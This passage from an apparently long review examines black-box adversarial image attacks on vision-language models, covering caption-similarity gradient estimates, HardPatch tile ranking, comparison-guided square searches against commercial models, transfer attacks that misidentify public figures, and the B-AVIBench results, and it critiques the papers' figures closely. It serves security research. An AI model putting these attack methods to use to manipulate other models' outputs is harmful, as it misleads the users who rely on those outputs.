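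The attacker also has to know the correct answer, which is easy for a photograph of a dog and harder for a page of dense text. The main drawback, as with classifiers, is that a pass-or-fail result doesn't show whether the search is making progress.

### Measuring how close two texts are

A text-similarity score provides more information. It is usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors a and b that CLIP's text encoder assigns to the model's reply and the target text, a·b / (|a||b|). If the attacker wants the caption "a sports car", the reply "a dog on a rug" might score 0.45, "a dog beside a toy car" 0.60 and "a red toy car" 0.75. Only the last reply is close to the target, but the rise from 0.45 to 0.60 already shows that the search is moving in the right direction. The score is a rough substitute for the probabilities that a score-based attacker sees.

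The search gets no signal when a change to the image leaves the answer's wording the same. A model that answers only yes or no gives almost no graded signal, whereas a small change in the image can show up at many points in a caption of a dozen words.

The scale is also easy to misread, because unrelated texts don't score zero. When Ai and colleagues compared replies to unaltered images with the single word "Unknown", the average scores were between 0.37 and 0.52, so a score of 0.5 may mean that the attack has achieved nothing. An encoder can also place "the light is red" close to "the light is green" because both are about traffic lights, even though the difference is crucial to a driver. *Chain of Attack* (2025) credits Zhao and colleagues with introducing CLIP scores as an automatic test of such attacks, and argues for more practical measures.

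Alternatively, a language model can compare the texts. In *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), the victim model describes the attacked image in one sentence of at most 20 words. A language model then rates, from 0 to 1, how closely this matches a description of the target image. It is instructed to give most weight to the main subject, disregard phrasing and small details, and allow extra information that doesn't contradict the other text. This deals with paraphrases and partial answers directly, but a changed number or colour may not lower the score, which would matter if the attacker's goal were exactly such a detail. The paper uses these ratings to evaluate finished attacks. To steer a search, the attacker would have to run the language model after every query.

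*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* uses replies only to help choose the meaning to aim for, so they can come from a model other than the victim. One version of the attack does this, and the victim receives no queries before the final test.

### Estimating a gradient from captions

Zhao and colleagues were already using text similarity inside a search in 2023. Their attack is targeted. Let F(x) be the similarity between the victim's reply to image x and the chosen target text. The attacker adds random noise to the image N times, reads N replies and computes

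g ≈ (1/(Nσ)) Σ [F(x + σuₙ) − F(x)] uₙ, summed over n = 1, …, N

where each uₙ is a random pattern and σ sets its strength. A pattern that brings the reply closer to the target enters the sum with a positive weight, and one that takes it further away enters with a negative weight. Bigger changes in similarity count for more. The paper calls this a random gradient-free estimate, since it needs no gradient from the model.

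Suppose the current reply has a similarity of 0.50 and the attacker tries four patterns on a two-pixel image, with σ = 1. Raising both pixels gives 0.56. Raising the first and lowering the second leaves the reply unchanged at 0.50. Lowering the first and raising the second gives 0.53, and lowering both gives 0.44. The attacker weights each pattern by the change in similarity it produced, so the pattern that left the reply unchanged contributes nothing. The weighted patterns average (0.0225, 0.0375), which means both pixels should rise and the second matters more.

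HopSkipJump uses a similar average that works only next to the decision boundary, but the estimate of Zhao and colleagues can be used wherever noise changes the wording of the answer. So their attacker can start with a faint perturbation and make it more effective, without first distorting the image heavily and then reducing the distortion.

Zhao and colleagues used eight steps of 100 probes each, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each step also needs the reply to the current image, so the attack takes about 8 × 101 = 808 queries. They set σ to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, so a typical probe changes each pixel value by about 8. Unlike HopSkipJump's tiny changes, noise of that size survives being saved as an ordinary image file. The estimate is still very rough, because even if similarity varied smoothly with the pixels, 100 probes of a 224 × 224 image would give a typical cosine of only about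 1/39 with the true direction.

This calculation uses no probabilities, although *B-AVIBench* claims that the attack needs them. Zhang and colleagues may have misread the notation in the 2023 paper, where p_θ looks like a probability but stands for the victim model that produces the text.

The search starts from an image computed on a surrogate, and the results show how much the queries added to it. The scores are similarities between the reply and the target text, averaged over five CLIP text encoders:

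| Victim | Original image | Transfer attack alone | Transfer attack, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Queries helped on all six open models. The results for Img2Prompt and LLaVA are the most informative for an attacker without a surrogate. On these two models, the transfer attack achieved almost nothing, but the queries raised the scores by 0.32 and 0.14, so the replies must have carried a usable signal. The starting image may still have helped in ways that its score doesn't reflect.

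It is harder to tell how often the victim described the target, because the scores are averages with no threshold for success. An average of 0.54 on LLaVA could mean that every caption moved a little towards the target, or that a minority of captions matched it well. The measure also resembles the quantity that the search maximises. Using five encoders reduces this concern, though all five belong to the CLIP family.

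### HardPatch: choosing where to put the noise

Adding noise to a whole image spreads the queries over many pixels that don't affect the reply. Ai and colleagues, whose paper appeared online in the peer-reviewed journal *Pattern Recognition* in June 2026, first look for the parts that do. Their attack, HardPatch, divides the image into 7 × 7 tiles and works as follows:

1. The attacker records the reply to the original image. Then the attacker blacks out one tile at a time and records the 49 new replies.
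2. Each tile m receives an importance score, I(m) = 1 − Sim(reply with tile m black, original reply). The attacker sorts the tiles by this score.
3. The attacker places random noise δ in the most important tile, then queries 200 slightly different versions, δ + Δₖ. The indicator φₖ is 1 if version k brings the reply closer to the target text than the current noise does, and 0 otherwise. In an untargeted attack, it is 1 if the reply moves further from the original one.
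4. The attacker averages the helpful changes and takes a step of fixed length in that direction:

   δ′ = δ + ḡ / ‖ḡ‖, where ḡ = (1/200) Σ φₖ Δₖ

5. After 100 such steps, the attacker stops if the similarity to the target exceeds 0.8, or, in an untargeted attack, if the similarity to the original reply is below 0.6. Otherwise the next tile gets the same treatment, up to a maximum of four.

If blacking out the tile over the dog's face changes the reply from "a dog on a rug" to "a furry animal on a rug", and the two sentences have a similarity of 0.8, that tile scores 0.2. Blacking out a tile of plain rug probably leaves the reply unchanged, so that tile scores zero. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss an object that shows up clearly in two places, because blacking out either one may leave the reply unchanged. Testing every pair of tiles would take another 1,176 queries,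 and testing larger groups would take many more.

The indicator φₖ discards information that Zhao and colleagues keep. A change that raises the similarity by 0.2 counts the same as one that raises it by 0.001, and a harmful change counts the same as a useless one. If none of the 200 versions improves the reply, as could easily happen with one-word answers, ḡ is zero and the formula gives no direction. All 200 comparisons also depend on a single reply to the current noise, so if that reply happens to score unusually low, most versions will look like improvements.

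Taken literally, the published formulas also bias the search toward brightening the tile. The random changes follow u·exp(u − 1), with u drawn evenly from −1 to 1. That expression runs from about −0.14 to 1 and averages 0.14, so it brightens pixels more than it darkens them. This bias doesn't cancel out when φₖ can only be 0 or 1. If about half of the 200 versions count as improvements, the average direction is almost entirely a general brightening of the tile, whichever versions helped. Ai and colleagues call the distribution "normalized", and if their code recentres it, the bias disappears.

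The other problem is that replacing a tile with random noise would usually change its values by far more than the limit of 16/255. To respect the limit, the attacker would have to add the noise to the original tile or trim it afterwards, but the update formula includes neither step. The stated limit alone is therefore not a reliable guide to how visible the tiles are.

### What the ranking contributes

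The best evidence for the method is a test in which Ai and colleagues chose the tiles in random order. Its conditions were otherwise the same, with "Unknown" as the target text and photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The table averages the published scores over four open models (BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP) and three tasks (classification, captioning and answering questions):

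| Tiles the attacker may alter | Similarity to "Unknown" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| One, ranked | 0.66 |
| Two, ranked | 0.75 |
| Three, ranked | 0.81 |
| Four, ranked | 0.85 |
| Four, in random order | 0.70 |

Two well-chosen tiles did better than four random ones for every model and every task. Ranking the tiles takes only 50 queries, including the one for the original reply, so it seems worthwhile regardless of the merits of the rest of the method.

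Ai and colleagues also checked whether the attack works merely by hiding the important parts of the picture. When they blacked out the tiles and added no noise, the similarity to "Unknown" stayed between 0.46 and 0.48, and the replies remained at least 0.91 similar to the original ones, so covering the tiles is clearly not enough. Tiles of unoptimised random noise would have been a stricter comparison, because they would have separated the effect of the search from the effect of placing noise in a sensitive area.

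The paper's targets "Unknown", "I do not know" and "I cannot answer" are also fairly easy, since a model might give those answers for a damaged picture. "Bomb" is a better test because nothing about an ordinary damaged photograph suggests it. Its averages ranged from 0.78 to 0.85, only slightly below those for "Unknown".

### Scores that depend on the stopping rule

Across three image collections, the four open models and the three tasks, average targeted scores ran from 0.80 to 0.88. Average untargeted scores, where lower is better for the attacker, ran from 0.49 to 0.60. Both ranges are close to the thresholds at which the search stops. A targeted search stops once the similarity passes 0.8, so a successful one usually ends with a score slightly above that. The scores show that most searches probably reached their threshold, but they are weak evidence of how far the attack could have pushed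 the model, so a difference between 0.84 on one model and 0.86 on another means almost nothing.

Two of the paper's other tests have the same weakness. Four tiles cover 8% of the image when it is cut into 49 tiles, 16% when it is cut into 25, and 5% when it is cut into 81, but the average score only varies between 0.83 and 0.85. Replacing CLIP with SentenceTransformer as the text encoder raises the scores by less than 0.01. Ai and colleagues conclude that the attack isn't sensitive to the encoder. That may be right, but if the search stops at 0.8 with either encoder, we would expect similar final scores anyway. The number of queries needed to reach the threshold would have been more informative.

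The comparison with earlier attacks is open to doubt for a different reason. On MS-COCO, HopSkipJump scored between 0.71 and 0.74 on three of the open models, QEBA between 0.74 and 0.77, and HardPatch between 0.84 and 0.87. Ai and colleagues state that all attacks in this comparison were limited to changes of 8/255. But HardPatch's figures exactly match the averages of its main results, and the stated limit for most of the paper's experiments is 16/255. Either the main results also used 8/255, or HardPatch was allowed changes twice as large as the other attacks were. The random-order test doesn't have this problem, which is another reason to give it more weight.

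### Defences and closed models

Ai and colleagues tested whether simple processing of the image would undo the attack. Randomly rotating the MS-COCO images lowered the average targeted score from 0.85 to 0.79. On ImageNet photographs, with three of the open models, the ranges were:

| Processing | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Colour distortion | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| JPEG compression | 0.75 to 0.76 |
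| Smoothing | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Patch diffusion | 0.71 to 0.73 |

By the paper's own threshold, the attack is less robust to these defences than the paper claims. Every average in the lower four rows is under 0.8, so many of the images must have stopped counting as successes. Still, the scores remain far above the 0.45 or so of an untouched image, and even patch diffusion, the most effective defence here, removed only about a third of the increase. The defences prevented many exact matches without restoring the original answers, and a user who got "not known" instead of "Unknown" would be no better off.

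The closed models produced lower scores, with ImageNet averages of 0.759 for OpenAI's GPT-4V (2023) and 0.772 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 (2024). Two newer open models, Qwen2-VL and Intern-VL, scored 0.814 and 0.798. A successful targeted search ends above 0.8, so an average below that implies that some attempts on both closed models failed.

The average score isn't enough to work out how many attempts succeeded. If successful attempts on GPT-4V averaged 0.84 and failed ones 0.60, about two thirds succeeded. If the failed ones averaged 0.75 instead, only about one in ten did. For these two models, the paper doesn't give a success rate, the number of images tested, or a score for the unaltered images. If the unaltered images scored about 0.45, as on the open models, the attack clearly changed the replies. The paper's claim that the attack can work on real commercial applications is plausible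 on this evidence, but how reliably it would work is unknown.

### The query count doesn't add up

HardPatch's most attractive claim is that it needs few queries. Ai and colleagues report 150 queries in one comparison and a typical range of 100 to 300 in another, but neither figure fits the settings they describe.

Ranking the tiles takes 50 queries. One step of optimisation takes 200 more, plus one if the attacker has to query the current noise again. The total after one step is therefore about 250, and a budget of 150 would run out halfway through that step. At the stated 100 steps per tile, one tile takes 20,000 queries and four take 80,000. In the published algorithm, the attacker checks for success only after finishing all 100 steps on a tile, so even an attack that succeeds on the first tile would take more than 20,000 queries. Few attacks can have succeeded that early, because the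 average score with only one tile allowed was 0.66.

The reported running times don't establish how many queries an attack uses. Ai and colleagues report about 0.1 seconds per query and 3 to 10 seconds per attack, which allows for 30 to 100 queries. Elsewhere they report 2.4 minutes per attack, enough for about 1,400 queries. At the same speed, 20,000 queries would take 33 minutes.

Perhaps the experiments used far fewer probes and steps than the paper states, or perhaps it reports optimisation steps as queries, in which case 150 steps would mean some 30,000 queries. For anyone who pays per query, an attack that needs 150 would be cheaper than that of Zhao and colleagues, which needs 808, and it wouldn't need a surrogate. An attack that needs 30,000 would cost about 37 times as much as theirs. Until someone repeats the experiment and counts the queries, there is no firm support for the claim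 that HardPatch is efficient or for the paper's finding that noise over the whole image takes about twice as many queries.

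## Can the model's own comparisons of two images guide the attack?

Text similarity gives the attacker little information when the victim model answers only yes or no. An attack that Zhang, Ding and colleagues published in October 2025 gets a finer signal by asking the model to compare two images. For example, the attacker sends two versions of a dog photograph that differ by one small change and asks which looks less like it contains a dog. If the model picks the new version, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker discards it and tries another.

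ADBA also compares two candidates, but the comparison shows which is better only when exactly one of them flips the label. Here the model can choose one image over the other even if it would label both as a dog, so the search can make progress far from the decision boundary without first damaging the photograph heavily. The attacker checks whether the attack has worked by asking the model a separate yes-or-no question about a single image.

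### Random search with coloured squares

The changes come from a score-based attack on classifiers, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Square Attack*. It works as follows:

1. The attacker covers the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, each of the three colours rises or falls by the full ε.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, sets all its values to the upper or the lower limit.
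3. The attacker queries the model. If the right label's lead over its nearest rival has shrunk, the square stays. Otherwise the attacker removes it.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller squares. On a 224 × 224 image, the width falls from 50 pixels to 3 over 10,000 queries.

Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a lead of 0.90. The attack adds a square over the dog's ear, which reduces the lead to 0.84, so it keeps the square. It then adds another on the rug, but this raises the lead to 0.86, so it removes that one. This method, called random search or hill climbing, only needs a way to tell whether the new image is better than the old one. It doesn't need a gradient or a boundary.

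Square perturbations suit convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A filter's output can change most when the perturbation covers the filter's whole window. If the attacker may alter 36 pixels and the filter is 3 × 3, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 3 × 12 strip contains 10, and a 2 × 18 strip contains none. The argument is weaker for vision transformers. LLaVA's encoder, for instance, cuts the image into fixed patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and the smallest squares in the search can't cover a whole patch.

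On ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05, the full method succeeded on all the test images after an average of 73 queries. Changing the same number of scattered pixels independently took 401. Grouping the independently changed pixels into squares took 153, so most of the reduction came from the shape. ADBA, which doesn't use the scores, needed 686 queries on the same network at the same limit. The photographs and settings differed, but the gap roughly indicates how much the scores help an attacker.

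### Why a comparison works better than a number

An attacker who can't see a model's scores could ask it to rate, from 1 to 100, how sure it is that the image contains a dog, but these ratings would guide a search little better than yes-or-no answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters whose logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its word probabilities) they could read. They ran the Square Attack on the logits and asked for a rating at every step. The ratings were mostly 0, 5 or 95, so a search that relied on them would get 95 repeatedly while the true score fell. The group found the same clustering in closed models.

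Next, they used the logits to check the model's choices between the current image and each new candidate. The choices were right on average. The model sometimes chose a worse candidate, but only when the two logits were close. More often, it rejected a better candidate.

Accepting a harmful change hurts the attack more than rejecting a helpful one, which only wastes a query. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidate changes would help the attack, the other 90 would hurt it by the same amount, and the model accepts half of the helpful ones. If it also accepts 2% of the harmful ones, the attacker gains five steps and loses about two. If it accepts 10% of them, the attacker loses nine steps and the image gets steadily worse. Zhang and colleagues found that closed models accept new candidates more readily than Qwen does, so they may also accept more harmful changes, though most of those may do little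 damage.

Text-only experiments also favour comparisons, though by less than the failure of the ratings might suggest. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) asked five language models multiple-choice questions from 14 collections. From pairs of these questions, each model then chose the one it was more confident it had answered correctly. The researchers used these choices to calculate a score for each question, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

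A good confidence score should be low where the answer is wrong, so that accuracy rises when the model skips low-scoring questions. By this measure, comparisons beat directly stated confidence by an average of 3.5%. Their lead was 1.7% over a method that samples 15 answers and ratings per question, though they did slightly worse than it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shrivastava and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of all examples in 12 collections, so the clustering isn't limited to images.

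Their setting was easier than the attacker's in two ways. The models compared different questions, which may vary widely in difficulty, while the attacker's two images are nearly identical. Each score also combined several comparisons, while the attacker acts on a single reply.

### Introspection, or just looking?

Zhang and colleagues describe the comparisons as a form of introspection, in which the model reports on its own confidence. Their published example allows a simpler explanation. In an attack on a photograph of a fish, the model justified its first choice by pointing to a purple square over the middle of the fish, and a later choice by pointing to a large green shape. These are colours that the method produces. A square turns purple when red and blue rise and green falls, and green when the reverse happens. The model may simply have judged which picture hid more of the fish, as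 a person could. (By the end of the attack, it took the fish for human skin.)

The search works under either explanation, but which one is correct matters for the paper's claim about capability. A stronger model might do better at comparisons only because it is better at spotting differences between pictures.

### Results on ten models

The main test was untargeted and used the 57 ImageNet photographs, with up to 1,000 queries and ε = 32/255. Zhang and colleagues also computed transfer attacks on three CLIP models, and then used those images as starting points for the comparison search. For the models that reveal token probabilities, an appendix gives results for a search guided by those instead of comparisons. Success rates, in per cent, were:

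| Model | Comparisons alone | Transfer alone | Transfer, then comparisons | Token probabilities alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0 | 68.4 | 71.9 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4 | 75.5 | 77.2 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 26.3 | 57.9 | 71.9 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 28.1 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 87.7 |
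| GPT-5 mini | 35.1 | 71.9 | 80.7 | not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6 | 35.1 | 59.6 | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0 | 49.1 | 56.1 | not available |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3 | 31.6 | 64.9 | not available |

Each of the 57 photographs accounts for 1.75 percentage points, so small differences in the table are unreliable. The best result for comparisons alone, 29 photographs on GPT-4o mini, is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 63%. The photographs are also probably harder to attack than average, because only those that all ten models recognised were included.

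Comparisons alone beat transfer alone only on Claude Haiku 3.5, breaking 26 photographs to transfer's 20. An attacker who can download a CLIP model would therefore usually do better to start with a transfer attack and then use comparisons to improve the result. On Opus 4, transfer broke 18 photographs, and adding comparisons broke another 19. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 33%" comes from this result and is a difference in percentage points. Comparisons alone broke 15 photographs on that model, so at least four of the 37 broken in total had resisted both methods separately. Adding comparisons broke only one more photograph on GPT-4o mini and one more on Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

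Zhang and colleagues also count the photographs on which either the comparison search or the combination succeeded. This adds at most two successes on any model, and it requires the attacker to run both searches.

The table has no control for unguided noise, and the paper's starting rate of 0% is for unaltered photographs. A fairer comparison would choose at random which squares to keep and then ask the same yes-or-no question. On VGG-16, an older classifier, the Square Attack's initial stripes alone changed the label of at least half of the images on which the attack eventually succeeded, at less than half the ε that Zhang and colleagues allow.

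The test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B is close to this control, because the model always chose the first of the two images, even when the researchers swapped them, so its choices contained no information. The three successes on this model probably came from the strength of the noise. If unguided noise succeeds no more often on the other models, most of the attack's successes there come from the search, but vision-language models may differ a good deal in their sensitivity to coloured squares.

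### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better and larger models are easier to attack because they compare images more reliably. They call this a security paradox. The three Qwen models fit the claim well, with 3, 12 and 27 successful attacks as size increases.

The same search with token probabilities helps to explain why. It broke 53 photographs on the 3B model, 55 on the 7B model and 47 on the 72B model, so the smallest model was easy to fool with a good signal and the largest was the hardest of the three. Comparisons broke about 6% as many photographs as probabilities did on the 3B model, 22% on the 7B model and 57% on the 72B model. Within this family, larger models' comparisons seem to guide the attack better, but that doesn't make the models more fragile in general.

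The two Llama models provide almost no evidence about the effect of model size, because comparisons broke 15 photographs on the smaller model and 16 on Llama-90B. Token probabilities should give an attacker at least as much information as the model's comparisons, yet the search that used them broke only 6 photographs on Llama-90B. This contradicts the paper's statement that access to probabilities raises success on every model tested. Perhaps the search followed a word whose probability hardly varied, but whatever the cause, the Llama baseline is a poor basis for conclusions about size.

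The paradox does not hold among the closed models. Claude Haiku 3.5, the least capable of the three Claude models, was the easiest to attack, with 26 successes, compared with 8 for Sonnet 3.7 and 15 for Opus 4. GPT-4o mini had 29, while the newer and more capable GPT-5 mini had 20. The nine-photograph gap between the GPT models is too small to establish that more capable models are harder to attack, and the closed models also differ in training and image encoders.

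The evidence supports at most the claim that a model must be able to tell two similar pictures apart before its comparisons are useful, which Qwen2.5-VL-3B can't do. Above that threshold, capability doesn't predict the success rate across these ten models. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless kept the general claim in the abstract listed for ICLR 2026.

### Targeted attacks

When the target was a randomly chosen object, such as a fish in place of the dog, the comparison search never succeeded on the Qwen and Llama models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to weak reasoning, since the model must weigh two conditions at once (a fish and no dog). The starting point may also contribute, because early in the search neither picture looks anything like a fish and the model has almost no basis for choosing between them. Targeted attacks that used token probabilities did work on both families,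 so the models could be fooled in this way, and the probabilities showed progress that the comparisons missed.

The search did work on stronger models, with the largest improvement on GPT-5 mini, where the success rate rose from 70.1% to 79.0%, or from 40 photographs to 45. A starting rate that high must come from a transfer attack, so the comparisons added five successes. This helps an attacker, but it is a much smaller achievement than steering the model to a chosen answer by comparisons alone.

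The success rule also makes the task easier than it sounds, because the question names the fish and the model only has to agree. An open question about what the picture shows would require the model to name the fish itself.

### Failures, remedies and later work

Models that always pick the same position are easy to detect, because the attacker can swap the images and ask again. Occasional wrong choices are harder to deal with. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking several times and taking a majority vote, or combining several wordings of the question. They tested neither method, and both would use up the query budget faster. Some models also refused to make the comparison, but the paper's example comes from its experiments on safety training, not from the image tests.

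Refusal could also serve as a defence. The group suggests training models to withhold feedback that could guide an attack, or having providers look for long runs of similar queries. It informed OpenAI and Anthropic of its findings before submitting the paper. A refusal rule would be hard to apply to pictures because a single query from the attack looks much like an ordinary request to compare two nearly identical photographs, such as when someone is checking a product for defects or choosing the sharper of two portraits.

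In May 2026, two members of the group attacked closed models again, this time without using the comparisons. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used only transfer from CLIP models, mostly at ε = 8/255, a quarter of the earlier limit. In one test, they altered photographs of ten public figures so that each would pass for one of the other nine, then asked four models who was shown. The models named the intended person in 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54.4% (Grok 4.2) of the 90 cases, and failed to name the real person in 84.4% to 95.6%. The gap between these two measures shows how much harder a targeted attack becomes when the model has to come up with the name itself.

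Another test measured how often the attack made six models dismiss eight photographs of real historical events as fake. Claude Opus 4.6 did so least often, in 37.5% of trials. Claude models were also among the hardest to fool by transfer in 2025, and comparisons added the most against one of them, Opus 4. The 2026 experiments don't show whether comparisons would help as much against Opus 4.6.

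## What happened when decision-based attacks were run on fourteen open models?

*B-AVIBench* appears to be the broadest test of decision-based attacks on vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind the comparison attack) ran three such attacks on fourteen open models from 2023 and early 2024. Most of these models have about 7 billion parameters, and the largest has 9 billion. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024) first released the results in March 2024 in an earlier version called *AVIBench*, and the final version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025.

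The benchmark divides its 2,550 items into ten tasks, which it groups into five abilities:

- Visual perception covers classifying images, counting objects and identifying which of several categories are present.
- Visual knowledge acquisition covers reading text, extracting information from documents and writing captions.
- Visual reasoning covers answering questions about an image and describing it with the help of outside knowledge.
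- Visual commonsense covers everyday properties such as colour, shape and material.
- Object hallucination covers whether the model reports objects that aren't in the picture.

### The noise decides whether the attack succeeds

Each attack has a budget of 1,500 queries per item and runs as follows:

1. The attacker adds random Gaussian noise to the image and gradually makes it stronger until the task score falls to zero, which counts as a success. This stage has a limit of 100 queries.
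2. PAR restores the original pixels patch by patch wherever the answer stays wrong.
3. The attacker spends the remaining queries on either the Boundary Attack or SurFree, starting from PAR's result.

The first stage determines whether the attack succeeds. The later stages can start only from a noisy image that brings the score to zero, and they accept only images that keep it there. As Zhang and colleagues point out, all three attacks therefore have the same success rate. That rate measures how often random noise brought the score to zero, since the search algorithms only make the change to the image smaller.

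The rate also depends on the choice to start from noise. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to "What animal is this?" could start from a photograph of a fish and gradually blend it into the photograph of the dog. This start would work on almost any model that uses the picture, so a failure in the benchmark doesn't mean a decision-based attack on that item is impossible.

Noise sometimes failed to make a model answer wrongly, which is odd because enough noise hides any picture. Either the noise was too weak to hide the image, or the model could answer correctly without seeing it. Zhang and colleagues don't state the maximum noise strength. On PandaGPT, the successful attacks on hallucination items still had an average L2 distance of 81.9 after PAR had removed as much noise as it could. That corresponds to a typical change of 54 steps out of 255 in every pixel value, so the noise was sometimes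 very strong. Some of the answers that stayed correct may have been guesses from the wording of the question.

### Success rates by model and ability

The table gives success rates in per cent, from the most to the least vulnerable model:

| Model | Perception | Knowledge | Reasoning | Commonsense | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 99 | 65 | 100 | 91 |
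| mPLUG-owl | 100 | 13 | 98 | 94 | 99 | 81 |
| Otter | 79 | 82 | 82 | 56 | 33 | 66 |
| LLaVA | 60 | 85 | 62 | 45 | – | 63 |
| VPGTrans | 65 | 59 | 65 | 36 | 66 | 58 |
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 73 | 70 | 55 | 24 | 43 | 53 |
| InstructBLIP | 53 | 54 | 66 | 37 | 44 | 51 |
| BLIP-2 | 58 | 58 | 51 | 33 | 37 | 47 |
| PandaGPT | 65 | 63 | 51 | 25 | 11 | 43 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40 | 10 | 44 | 33 | 83 | 42 |
| ShareGPT4V | 34 | 10 | 45 | 36 | 80 | 41 |
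| InternLM-XComposer | 44 | 9 | 35 | 38 | 68 | 39 |
| Moe-LLaVA | 37 | 10 | 37 | 29 | – | 28 |
| OpenFlamingo-V2 | 21 | 10 | 23 | 17 | 1 | 14 |
| All models | 57 | 43 | 57 | 40 | 55 | 50 |

A dash means the model already scored zero on the unaltered images. The paper's results table gives LLaVA an average of 51%, apparently because someone divided the sum of its four rates by five. The correct figure is 63%, which the paper uses in its ranking of the models.

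Zhang and colleagues conclude that perception and reasoning are the most vulnerable abilities and commonsense the least. But the rates for different abilities aren't directly comparable, because the tasks have different scoring rules and some are easier to guess. The gap between perception and hallucination is also only two points.

The strangest results are in the knowledge column, where eight models have rates between 54% and 93% and the other six have rates between 9% and 13%. One of the six is mPLUG-owl, which failed on at least 94% of the items for every other ability. If the six were just better at reading noisy text, the rates would probably be spread more gradually. It seems more likely that something about their replies made a score of exactly zero rare. For example, a long reply might share a word or two with the correct answer by chance. Zhang and colleagues treat the low rates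 as satisfactory robustness and don't discuss the gap.

OpenFlamingo-V2's 1% on hallucination may not reflect good vision either. In the benchmark's separate yes-or-no test of bias, it scored 100% on recognising unsafe images but 4% on questions about race, where "no" appears to be the right answer. A model that answers "yes" to almost everything would produce that pattern. If the right answer to a hallucination item is "yes", noise wouldn't change such a model's answer. However, a bias towards "yes" can't explain its low rates on captions or open questions.

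### How large were the changes?

The distances are averages over successful attacks only:

| Ability | Items | After PAR | PAR, then Boundary Attack | PAR, then SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 450 | 24.64 | 10.89 | 2.13 |
| Knowledge | 950 | 14.70 | 8.10 | 0.57 |
| Reasoning | 750 | 21.80 | 10.44 | 2.55 |
| Commonsense | 250 | 27.43 | 11.51 | 5.94 |
| Hallucination | 150 | 35.05 | 11.34 | 5.34 |

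Some of the published averages are slightly off, but not by enough to matter. The plain means of the fourteen models' perception distances are 24.0, 10.4 and 2.0.

Zhang and colleagues don't state the pixel scale for their distances, which can't be interpreted without it. They follow the measure of Shi and colleagues, who round every image to whole colour steps before querying the model. On a scale from 0 to 255, two different rounded images would be at least 1 apart. Shi and colleagues report a median of 0.14 in one test, so their pixel values must run from 0 to 1. The benchmark probably uses the same scale. On the 0 to 255 scale, a distance of 2.13 would be equivalent to changing about four of the 150,528 values by one step each, which is hard to believe as an average across fourteen models.

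Dividing a distance d by √150,528, which is 388, and multiplying by 255 gives the typical change per value. For perception, this is 16.2 steps after PAR, 7.2 after the Boundary Attack and 1.4 after SurFree. These are root-mean-square changes, which give large changes more weight than a simple average does. PAR's noise is more visible than the same amount of noise spread over the whole picture because it sits in a few patches. If it covers a quarter of the picture, the typical change there is 32 steps. The Boundary Attack's average distance is a little below 12.2, the distance that results from changing every value by 8/255. A change of SurFree's size would usually be invisible.

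SurFree's average distance is surprisingly small, at a fifth of the Boundary Attack's in perception and a fourteenth in knowledge. When Shi and colleagues ran the same combinations on image classifiers, SurFree usually did better too, but its median distance was rarely less than half of the Boundary Attack's. The two studies used different models and query budgets, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

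The averages also can't be used to rank the models, because each covers a different set of items. A model that fails only on its easiest items may have a small average distance even though it is harder to attack overall. *SurFree* reports the share of all images that the attack breaks within a fixed distance, but the benchmark has no equivalent measure.

### Why MiniGPT-4 came first in one test and last in another

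Zhang and colleagues tested the models on ordinary image corruptions such as blur and fog, and scored robustness as one minus the average proportional drop in the task score. MiniGPT-4 tied with Otter for the highest score, 0.93 out of 1. In the decision-based test, where the score is one minus the attack's success rate, MiniGPT-4 scored 0.09, the lowest of all the models. A model with unstable answers would produce both results.

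Suppose a model ignores the picture and answers yes-or-no questions at random. It gets half of them right on both clear and blurred images, so it looks robust to corruption. An attacker then takes the questions it answered correctly and sends each one repeatedly with a little noise added to the image. Half of the answers are wrong on the first try, and after seven tries fewer than one in a hundred questions has been answered correctly every time. The attack succeeds on nearly every question even though the noise has no effect.

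If the model answers wrongly 1% of the time regardless of the noise, 100 tries produce at least one wrong answer on 63% of items. At a 5% error rate, this rises to 99%. Random errors largely cancel out in the corruption test, which compares average scores, but they accumulate in a search that stops at the first failure.

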